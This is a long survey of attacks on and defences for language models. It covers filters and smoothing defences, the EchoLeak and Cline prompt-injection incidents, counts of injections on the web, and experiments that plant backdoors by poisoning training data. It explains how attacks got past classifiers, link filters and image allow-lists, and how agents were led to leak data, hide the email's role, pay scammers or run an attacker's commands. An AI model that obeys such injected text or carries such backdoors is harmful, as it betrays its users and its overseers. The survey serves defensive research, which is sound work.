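Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give an informal argument that no fixed policy can get every case right. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and add that the head of department has approved it. If the assistant acts on such statements, an attacker can forge one, but if it ignores them, it will hold up genuine refunds. To avoid both errors, it needs evidence from outside the email, such as a record in the approvals system.

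Filters have limits even when the text contains everything needed to recognise an attack. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models any filter much faster than the model will miss some adversarial prompts. The proof relies on a specially constructed model, so it does not show how often a filter fails in an ordinary product.

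### Image methods rewritten for text

Most attempts to adapt image defences targeted jailbreaks, where the harmful request is at least present in the words. This makes the task easier than the one in the Anna example.

Jain and colleagues tested a filter that blocks prompts with high perplexity, meaning text that is improbable according to a language model. On five models, it caught essentially all prompts produced by GCG, an attack that adds a near-gibberish suffix to a harmful request. It also blocked 6% of harmless prompts on average, or 9% when it examined ten tokens at a time. When they made GCG's optimiser keep perplexity low as well, its suffixes mostly stopped working, whereas an image attack would probably have evaded detection and still worked.

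That success depended on the weakness of one optimiser, and the filter came with no guarantee. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) report in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that within months other researchers had built attacks that read naturally and passed such filters. A prompt injection in plain English likewise gives a perplexity filter little to detect. *MemPoison* (2026) found the same weakness when attackers planted natural-looking text in an agent's memory, and a filter strict enough to make a difference also made the agent noticeably less useful.

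Paraphrasing a prompt corresponds to cleaning a picture before classification. A second model rewrites the prompt, which tends to destroy a carefully tuned attack suffix. On Vicuna, an open chatbot model, paraphrasing cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix, but it also lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts by 10–15%. Jain and colleagues then found an input that made a paraphrasing model return the attack text intact, so an attacker who knows the paraphraser can get past it. A prompt injection can survive paraphrasing even without such an input, because a faithful paraphrase of "Send the file to Anna" is still an instruction to send the file.

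They also tried a simplified form of adversarial training, using harmful prompts written by people because generating new GCG attacks at every step would have taken too much computation. GCG still succeeded 95–96% of the time.

#### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomised smoothing. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then takes a majority vote on whether the answers are jailbroken and returns one that matches the result. Without this defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With more than six copies and randomly swapped characters, both rates fell below 1%. The defence only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes fluent persuasive prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4. Changing characters also makes the model somewhat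 worse at ordinary tasks. In one setting, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it works when fewer than k of its characters change and fails when k or more do. Robey and colleagues' formula gives the chance that a vote defeats such a suffix. Their average Llama 2 prompt has 168 characters, of which 95 are the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k = 5, the attack fails on about 99% of the copies, and the vote almost always stops it. If k = 12, the attack fails on only about 9% of the copies and almost always succeeds.

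The value of k depends on the attack, which the attacker chooses. Cohen and colleagues could calculate their radius from the votes on a single picture, but a deployer of SmoothLLM cannot measure k for an attack that nobody has written yet. A fluent sentence usually remains understandable despite a few typing errors, which probably explains the weaker result against PAIR.

Later work replaced random character changes with changes better suited to language. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses a vote over rewrites of the prompt that keep its meaning, and reports a better balance between safety and usefulness. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a general theoretical analysis of smoothing defences. Both papers address jailbreaks, and a rewrite that keeps the meaning of a text also keeps any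 instruction injected into it.

#### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' certificate for their erase-and-check defence requires no assumption about how fragile the attack is. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. Erase-and-check removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to 20, and runs a safety filter on the full text and each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of the shortened versions must be the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags that prompt on its own, erase-and-check rejects it with any suffix of up to 20 tokens.

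The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's ordinary detection rate on harmful prompts, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. The procedure still passed 97% of safe prompts. A small classifier trained for the task did better on both measures. But the computation required rises steeply if the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, because the software must then try erasing every combination of tokens. A prompt of 100 tokens has more than a billion possible sets of six.

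The certificate covers harmful prompts that the filter already recognises, with a limited number of tokens added, but not reworded requests. It also assumes that added words never make a harmful prompt harmless. If the filter flags "Send the file to Anna", the version that erases words from anywhere in the text will also reject "Do not send the file to Anna", because erasing "Do not" leaves the first sentence. If the filter accepts "Send the file to Anna" because users often say it, the certificate gives no protection when a stranger writes it.

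#### Certified retrieval

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, the defence closest to the problem of indirect prompt injection. In ordinary retrieval, the software joins ten passages into one input, and a single malicious passage can control the answer. RobustRAG gives the model each passage separately and combines the ten answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. For short answers, it keeps only keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers, then has the model write a final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages. An alternative version combines the model's next-token predictions from the separate passages.

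Here the attacker's budget is the number of passages they can corrupt, and a corrupted passage can contain anything. With one corrupted passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues certified correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. In tests with actual prompt injections, the defence cut the attack success rate from 66–100% to 15% or less. The certified rate necessarily drops to zero when five of the ten passages are corrupt, because the uncorrupted passages are no longer a majority.

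This budget is more realistic than a limit on tokens. A firm may have good reason to believe that an attacker controls one search result but not five. It has no such reason when an assistant summarises a single email, because the attacker may have written the only passage. The certificate also covers only the accuracy of answers, not the actions an agent takes. Calculating it requires the uncorrupted passages and the correct answer, so it describes performance on a test set and guarantees nothing about a customer's new question.

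### Whether the problem is the same

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers had studied for a decade. They have good reason to. Developers again reported near-perfect results against fixed sets of attacks, and adaptive attacks then broke twelve of the defences. Attackers could fool a detector and the model behind it at once, as they had with images. Training on a fixed set of known attacks again failed to protect against new ones.

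Rando and colleagues argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and they see little hope of principled defences while nobody can formally state the attacker's goal or limits. They disagree with Nasr and colleagues less than it seems. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr helped write both papers, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing language-model defences is more like computer security than the image research, which had "clean definitions" and strong automatic attacks. Language-model defences still need full testing by informed attackers who adapt to them, but the guarantee against small changes does not carry over because it needs a fixed label and a credible limit on the change.

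One objection Rando and colleagues consider is that researchers could set artificial limits for text, such as a maximum length for the attacker's addition, and make progress on those as they did with images. Erase-and-check takes this approach, and Rando and colleagues favour such well-defined problems for scientific purposes. Another objection they consider is that jailbreaks may be easier to defend against than image attacks, because a model should refuse certain content in every context. Even if this is true of jailbreaks, it does not help with prompt injection, because users sometimes do want the model to send a file.

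Other kinds of guarantee are still possible. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tracks the source of every piece of data in an agent and proves limits on what untrusted data can influence, even if an attacker writes all of that data. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) compares an agent with a hypothetical copy that has the same plan and permissions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing more from it than from the copy.

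In one of Dongol's examples, a user lets the agent send a calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who obtains the calendar through an injected instruction gains nothing, since a genuine request would have produced it. Obtaining a password reset code would be a gain, because the twin would never send one. Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if, before it first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. The theorem holds however the attacker words the injection, but it assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model's decision to obey does not depend on the secrets. The standard covers only leaks, so an agent could meet it and still delete files on a stranger's orders, or be too restricted to do its job.

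## Prompt injection in two products: an office assistant and a coding tool

Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding tool Cline were both vulnerable because a model could still take actions after reading text from a stranger. In 2025, researchers used an email to make Copilot leak private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known abuse. In February 2026, an intruder published an unauthorised version of Cline, probably after planting instructions for an AI agent that Cline's developers used. That version had about 4,000 downloads.

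### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers questions and drafts text inside Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It can search the emails and files that its user has permission to open. Outsiders cannot query a company's Copilot, but they can send email to its employees, and Copilot searches that mail too.

Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on this arrangement in January 2025, reported it privately to Microsoft, and published it in June under the name EchoLeak. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from Aim's account. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the software retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot follows the instructions, picks out sensitive details from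 the retrieved material and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer. The chat window automatically requests the image from that address. The request carries the details to the attacker, and the employee sees what looks like a broken image.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee does not have to click on anything. The attack still requires the employee to use Copilot, and the attacker cannot choose when they do so or what they ask, so the leak depends on what Copilot has retrieved.

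The attack had to get past three Microsoft safeguards. A classifier scanned incoming text for prompt injections but missed this email, which the researchers had worded as a request to the human recipient. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The chat window could load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the researchers routed the data through that service. They also included an instruction in the email that Copilot should not mention it, so the employee had no clue to the cause.

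Like injection detectors generally, the classifier was weak against plain, polite text. The link filter and the list of approved addresses, by contrast, are ordinary software controls of the kind the NCSC recommends relying on. They failed because of specific gaps that engineers could find and close.

The most important permission was the chat window's freedom to contact outside addresses without asking the user. Without it, the email could still have misled Copilot, but the details would have stayed on the employee's screen unless the employee clicked a link. An earlier Copilot flaw did require such a click. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that a researcher discovered it in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July. Reddy and Gujral also recommend separating outside email from internal documents in the model's input, which would stop the attack at an earlier step but make Copilot somewhat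 less useful.

Microsoft gave the flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2025-32711, a critical score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is high, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores are for an attack that requires no account and no action by the user. Microsoft also classed the damage as spreading beyond the flawed component, which raises a score, according to its catalogue entry, reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025).

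Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published the entry on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that users did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral write that, among other changes, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

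EchoLeak is good evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but it doesn't show that anyone lost data. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a production system, though "weaponized" is a strong word because the attack was a test by researchers. Customers would find it hard to check Microsoft's statement, however, because their own network records would probably have shown only a request to a Microsoft address.

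ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, could have left even less evidence for a victim to find. Hidden instructions in an email made the tool search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's address. The data left from the service's own servers, so the transfer might never appear in the records of the user's browser or employer. A researcher reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

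Microsoft has since published advisories on two related flaws through which Copilot could disclose information, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-42824*. It describes both as fully mitigated, and classes the second as command injection, the same label it gave EchoLeak.

### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with about 5 million installations. Its developers work on GitHub, a site for shared software projects where anyone can open an "issue" to report a problem. On 21 December 2025 they added an automated workflow that put text from each new issue into a prompt for Anthropic's model Claude, which then responded to the issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, any GitHub user could trigger this workflow, and Claude could run shell commands, which are instructions to the computer it was working on.

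The issue workflow had no permission to change Cline's code or publish anything, but it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the workflow that built Cline's nightly test releases. An attacker who could run code in the issue workflow could plant files in the cache, which the nightly workflow would then load and run. The nightly workflow held the credentials for publishing Cline, and these also worked for ordinary releases.

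The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the weakness in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report or three further messages, so Khan made the weakness public on 9 February in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026). Cline removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers download JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one working. Cline's staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

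At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The intruder left the program itself unchanged from the previous version and added only an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., so the exposure lasted about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, Briefly's repost of an article by The Hacker News (2026). Some of those downloads may have been automated, so the number of people affected is uncertain. Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

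#### Which links are established

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found evidence that the theft came before Cline removed the workflow. With an AI investigation tool, Bargury recovered a deleted GitHub issue from a public archive. An unknown user had opened the issue on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post, with a planted instruction in the title, and closed it about five minutes later. The instruction's wording followed tests that Khan had run in a publicly visible copy of the project. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation of the flaw to eight days after the disclosure, but Cline had removed the workflow by then, so if the theft happened through the workflow, it must have come earlier.

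| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text could reach an agent with shell access | Cline confirms the workflow's settings | Established |
| Such text could make the agent run an attacker's code | It did in every test Khan ran on a copy of the project | Established for the copy |
| Someone tried this on the real project | The deleted issue that Bargury recovered | Established |
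| The attempt worked and reached the release workflow | Odd failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February | Inferred |
| The intruder obtained the npm token this way | The nightly workflow held the token, and someone claimed to have it on 10 February | Inferred |
| Someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline's investigation and the published package | Established |

The failures in the nightly jobs match the traces of a tool for attacking GitHub caches that Khan had written and released. Khan considered the issue workflow "the most obvious path" for the intruder but wrote that the first step was unclear. Cline's post-mortem is similarly cautious, describing what an attacker could have done with the workflow and then moving straight to the use of the token. Bargury concludes with high confidence that the user who opened the issue also stole the token and published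 the package. The timing fits that conclusion, and prompt injection was probably the way in, but the scripts that the planted instruction would have fetched are gone, and neither Cline, Khan nor Bargury presents a record of Claude obeying it on Cline's own system.

The intruder's motive also has to be inferred. Bargury found that the same user had probed another company's GitHub automation the day before, and thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter making a demonstration, because the package was harmless.

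#### What would have stopped it

If the inferred chain is right, the attack depended on Claude's access to the shell. A model that sorts bug reports needs only to read the report, look through the code and post a reply. Without the shell, a planted title might have produced a foolish reply, but it could not have run the intruder's code or reached the cache. Khan recommended removing shell access and the ability to write and edit files. Cline has since deleted the AI workflows and limited any future ones to read-only access. Revoking the right token would also have prevented the February release, even if it had already been stolen.

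Cline also stopped using the cache in its release jobs and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular job and version of the code. Staff now test whether an old credential still works instead of trusting a management page. Cline checked every release since 21 December across four distribution channels and found no other unauthorised version. It admitted to Khan that its response to the original report had been unacceptable. That failure had more to do with vulnerability disclosure than with AI security.

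GitHub's advisory rates the incident as low severity, which Bargury disputes. The rating is reasonable for the package, since it installed unwanted but legitimate software and Cline found no sign of stolen user data, but it doesn't reflect the access the intruder probably had. Until 9 February, the exposed credentials also covered Cline's extension for code editors, which many developers update automatically. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline and sells scanning tools, points out that a malicious extension could have run on developers' machines with access to passwords, keys and source code.

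### How common such attacks are

The largest public count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as instructions to disregard earlier orders, and found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials or articles about prompt injection. After a partly automated review, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

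That is about 8 pages in a million. Relatively few people were responsible for even this small number, since site operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites, often on many pages. For example, one instruction to tell a story appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

For their analysis of the injections' aims, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They had searched those engines specifically for injections, so the additions cannot be used to estimate the rate. An injection can have more than one aim, so the figures below add up to more than the total of 15,387.

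| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or a system prompt | 13 |

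All of these count as prompt injection, but few resemble EchoLeak. Most seem to come from publishers and individuals who object to AI systems collecting their pages or want to waste those systems' time. About 87% were invisible to human visitors, usually because they were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. They also tended to last, as 65.8% of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier already had an injection then.

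Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. For commercial models with unpublished weights, it was 0.6% overall. The average is low partly because some runs failed when the page was too long for the model. In six runs, the model warned about the injection and then obeyed it. The models had no tools, so the experiment measured changes to summaries and not actions such as payments.

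The count is a lower bound. A search for known English phrases misses unusual wording, other languages and text in images, and it can miss injections that a website shows only to AI visitors. Some of the most worrying routes are also outside any web archive. EchoLeak used private email, which an archive of public pages doesn't contain, and a monthly crawl would probably have missed an issue that stayed open on Cline's GitHub page for five minutes.

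Google, which sells AI models and security services, reached a similar view of the public web in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). Its researchers searched several editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, sorted the matches with the Gemini model and checked them by hand. They found pranks, attempts to get a business recommended and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and looked like experiments. The number of injections classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be from a very small base. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

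Companies that sell protection tend to describe the problem more urgently. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes indirect prompt injection as "actively weaponized" and recommends the company's products. Its strongest example is a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real advertisement checker.

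Unit 42 also grades severity by what the attacker wanted. It found that 14.2% of the injections in its data were attempts to destroy data, which it grades as critical. An instruction to delete a server's files gets that grade even if no model that reads the page can delete anything, so the figure measures attackers' intent rather than the rate of damage.

The payment scams that Zscaler, another security vendor, described in mid-2026 came closer to theft. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page for a piece of software. Hidden text on the page told AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave them a way to pay. Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. The agent made the payment when running on 4 of the 26 models tested.

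A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for models to treat it as genuine. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, two models each accepted the fake in one of the test conditions. This is useful evidence that a trusted reference helps models reject fakes, but it came from an agent that Zscaler had set up for the purpose, and the company overstates the results by calling them "measurable real-world impact".

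Counts from different vendors should not be added together either, because they can overlap. For example, a fake running-shoe site appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's lists of malicious sites.

It is unknown whether anyone lost money to the payment scam. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none matched the small sum requested of AI agents, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The page also had a payment request for human visitors, so even a matching payment would not prove that an agent made it. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns resulted in financial losses, but Zscaler's report contains no evidence of any.

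## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

Deleting a poisoned page does not help once a developer has trained a model on it. In October 2025, an experiment much larger than earlier ones found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the pre-training data, and would therefore need twenty times as many poisoned documents for a model trained on twenty times as much text. The size of training sets therefore seemed to limit the threat. Earlier experiments gave the attacker 0.1% of the data, which for a model with 13 billion weights could mean more than 150,000 documents.

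### Backdoored classifiers and cheap domains

Some of the best-known early work on backdoors concerned image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered customers who pay someone else to train a network or who start from one that a stranger has trained. They built classifiers for handwritten digits and US street signs that failed on inputs the attacker had chosen. On the customer's own test pictures, these classifiers did as well as the best networks without backdoors, so a customer who tested only ordinary pictures would not have noticed the backdoor.

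In that scenario the attacker runs the training. Someone who only writes web pages has to get material into a dataset first. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheap that could be. Carlini and colleagues studied ten image collections that developers download from lists of web addresses, and calculated the cost of buying the expired domains on those lists. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. In a simulation on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the collection, and made a model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time.

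AI developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which were taken on a predictable schedule. Moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an attacker could time an edit so that the snapshot captured it first. Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the image collections for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them and found none.

### What the experiment did

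*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI and data science. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

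The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Anthropic says it chose this harmless behaviour because it is easy to measure and shows up in a model that has only been through pre-training. Researchers can often test for more dangerous behaviours, such as writing insecure code, only after further training.

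To measure the attack's success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs. Gibberish has high perplexity, and an increase of 50 already meant the text was visibly damaged. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents produced an average increase of more than 200 at the end of training, while the attack failed with 100.

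The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share |
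|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

The extra clean text gave the larger models no visible protection. With 500 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes began to produce gibberish at about the same point in training. With 250, the smallest model started last and showed the weakest effect.

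### When the count matters and when the share does

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the new data, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same training batch, the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour. They suspect that a model has to adjust its weights a certain number of times in succession to learn it.

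In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples needed depended little on the size of the dataset. The researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language-switch backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a similar threshold of about 50 for a different backdoor, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion weights.

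Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. The trigger's rarity probably matters too. Clean documents hardly ever contain it, so adding more of them does not teach the model to respond to it normally.

That would also explain why the share of poisoned data matters again in attacks without a trigger. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the attacker uses fine-tuning data to give a model a hidden liking for something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, that shows in its answers to ordinary questions. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, which is the same share. Here the clean examples may well pull the model the other way.

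Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the general damage that corrupted text does to a model, again without a trigger. Their results roughly fit

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants grew with the size of the model. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore still has to think in percentages, while one who wants a reaction to a rare phrase may not.

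### Larger models, harmful behaviour and later training

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of the time, and it learned only to produce nonsense. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes both limits and concludes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

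A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful behaviour from start to finish in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pre-trained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that write computer commands. The backdoor made an agent write a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The trigger was either a rare string, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent reads, or a company's name in a file path, which a victim's own request might contain.

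With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the file-path backdoor made the largest model produce the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, and in about 51% of single attempts. The rates for the rare string were much lower, at 10.5% and 1.8%. Larger models were more vulnerable to the file-path backdoor. It succeeded at least once in 32 attempts for 13.1% of requests in the smallest model and 51.9% in the middle one.

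But 250 documents failed in all three models. In a single run with the rare string, 2,500 documents gave the largest model a success rate of only 1.4%, even with 32 attempts per request. Higher doses did not reveal a constant number that worked across model sizes either. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. These were single runs, and results varied widely even between repeated runs of the same design, so they do not rule out some larger constant. They do show that 250 is the threshold for one easy behaviour and that risk assessments should not use it as a general figure.

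Evidence on later training is also mixed. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor's language switch almost disappeared. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%. This test favoured the defender, who knew which behaviour to correct. Hu and colleagues used clean training that did not target the backdoor, and the success rate in their largest model was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Other backdoors have survived safety training.

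False opinions seem to fade more easily. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Ordinary instruction training reduced the gap to 2.6 points. In a model one-twentieth the size, the gap fell only from 18.6 to 7.4 points. The training therefore removed more of the bias from the larger model, whereas Hu and colleagues' results might lead one to fear the opposite.

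### Getting past the curators

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would need developers to crawl the documents and keep them after cleaning the data. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main difficulty, and points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make that page longer.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted on other people's websites. They worked on stored copies of web pages and posted nothing on live sites. Of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. When they substituted their own text for existing comments, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Only 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality that the makers of Dolma 3, an open training set, had used. The chance for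 a page chosen at random is the product:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the final dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider that feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,000 comments.

This calculation probably overstates the attacker's chances. The comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Many sites also block automated posting. But an attacker can choose pages likely to pass the filters, and developers of open datasets publish their filters.

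AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group about poisoning AI data that gained 46,000 followers in about eight months. It reports one success, in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a false claim from a page it just retrieved, so this is not evidence that anyone poisoned a model's training.

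### Defences before training

A developer can record where each document came from and check that it has not changed. Carlini and colleagues recommended using hashes to detect changes, and six of the ten datasets they studied adopted them. But a hash check also fails when a website resizes a picture, so strict checking discards good data. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. For snapshots such as Wikipedia's, the researchers suggested visiting pages in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

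Graf and colleagues proposed treating comments differently from the main text of a page. A developer could remove the comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare two crawls of the same page and check the new text more closely. These measures would also exclude or give less weight to some useful text, since public discussions contain a good deal of it.

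Ordinary data cleaning removes some poison by accident. The filters in Graf and colleagues' test rejected most pages with planted comments, but nearly as many pages with genuine ones, because they select for quality, not intent. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because each planted comment was on a different page. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. Rewriting destroyed planted gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

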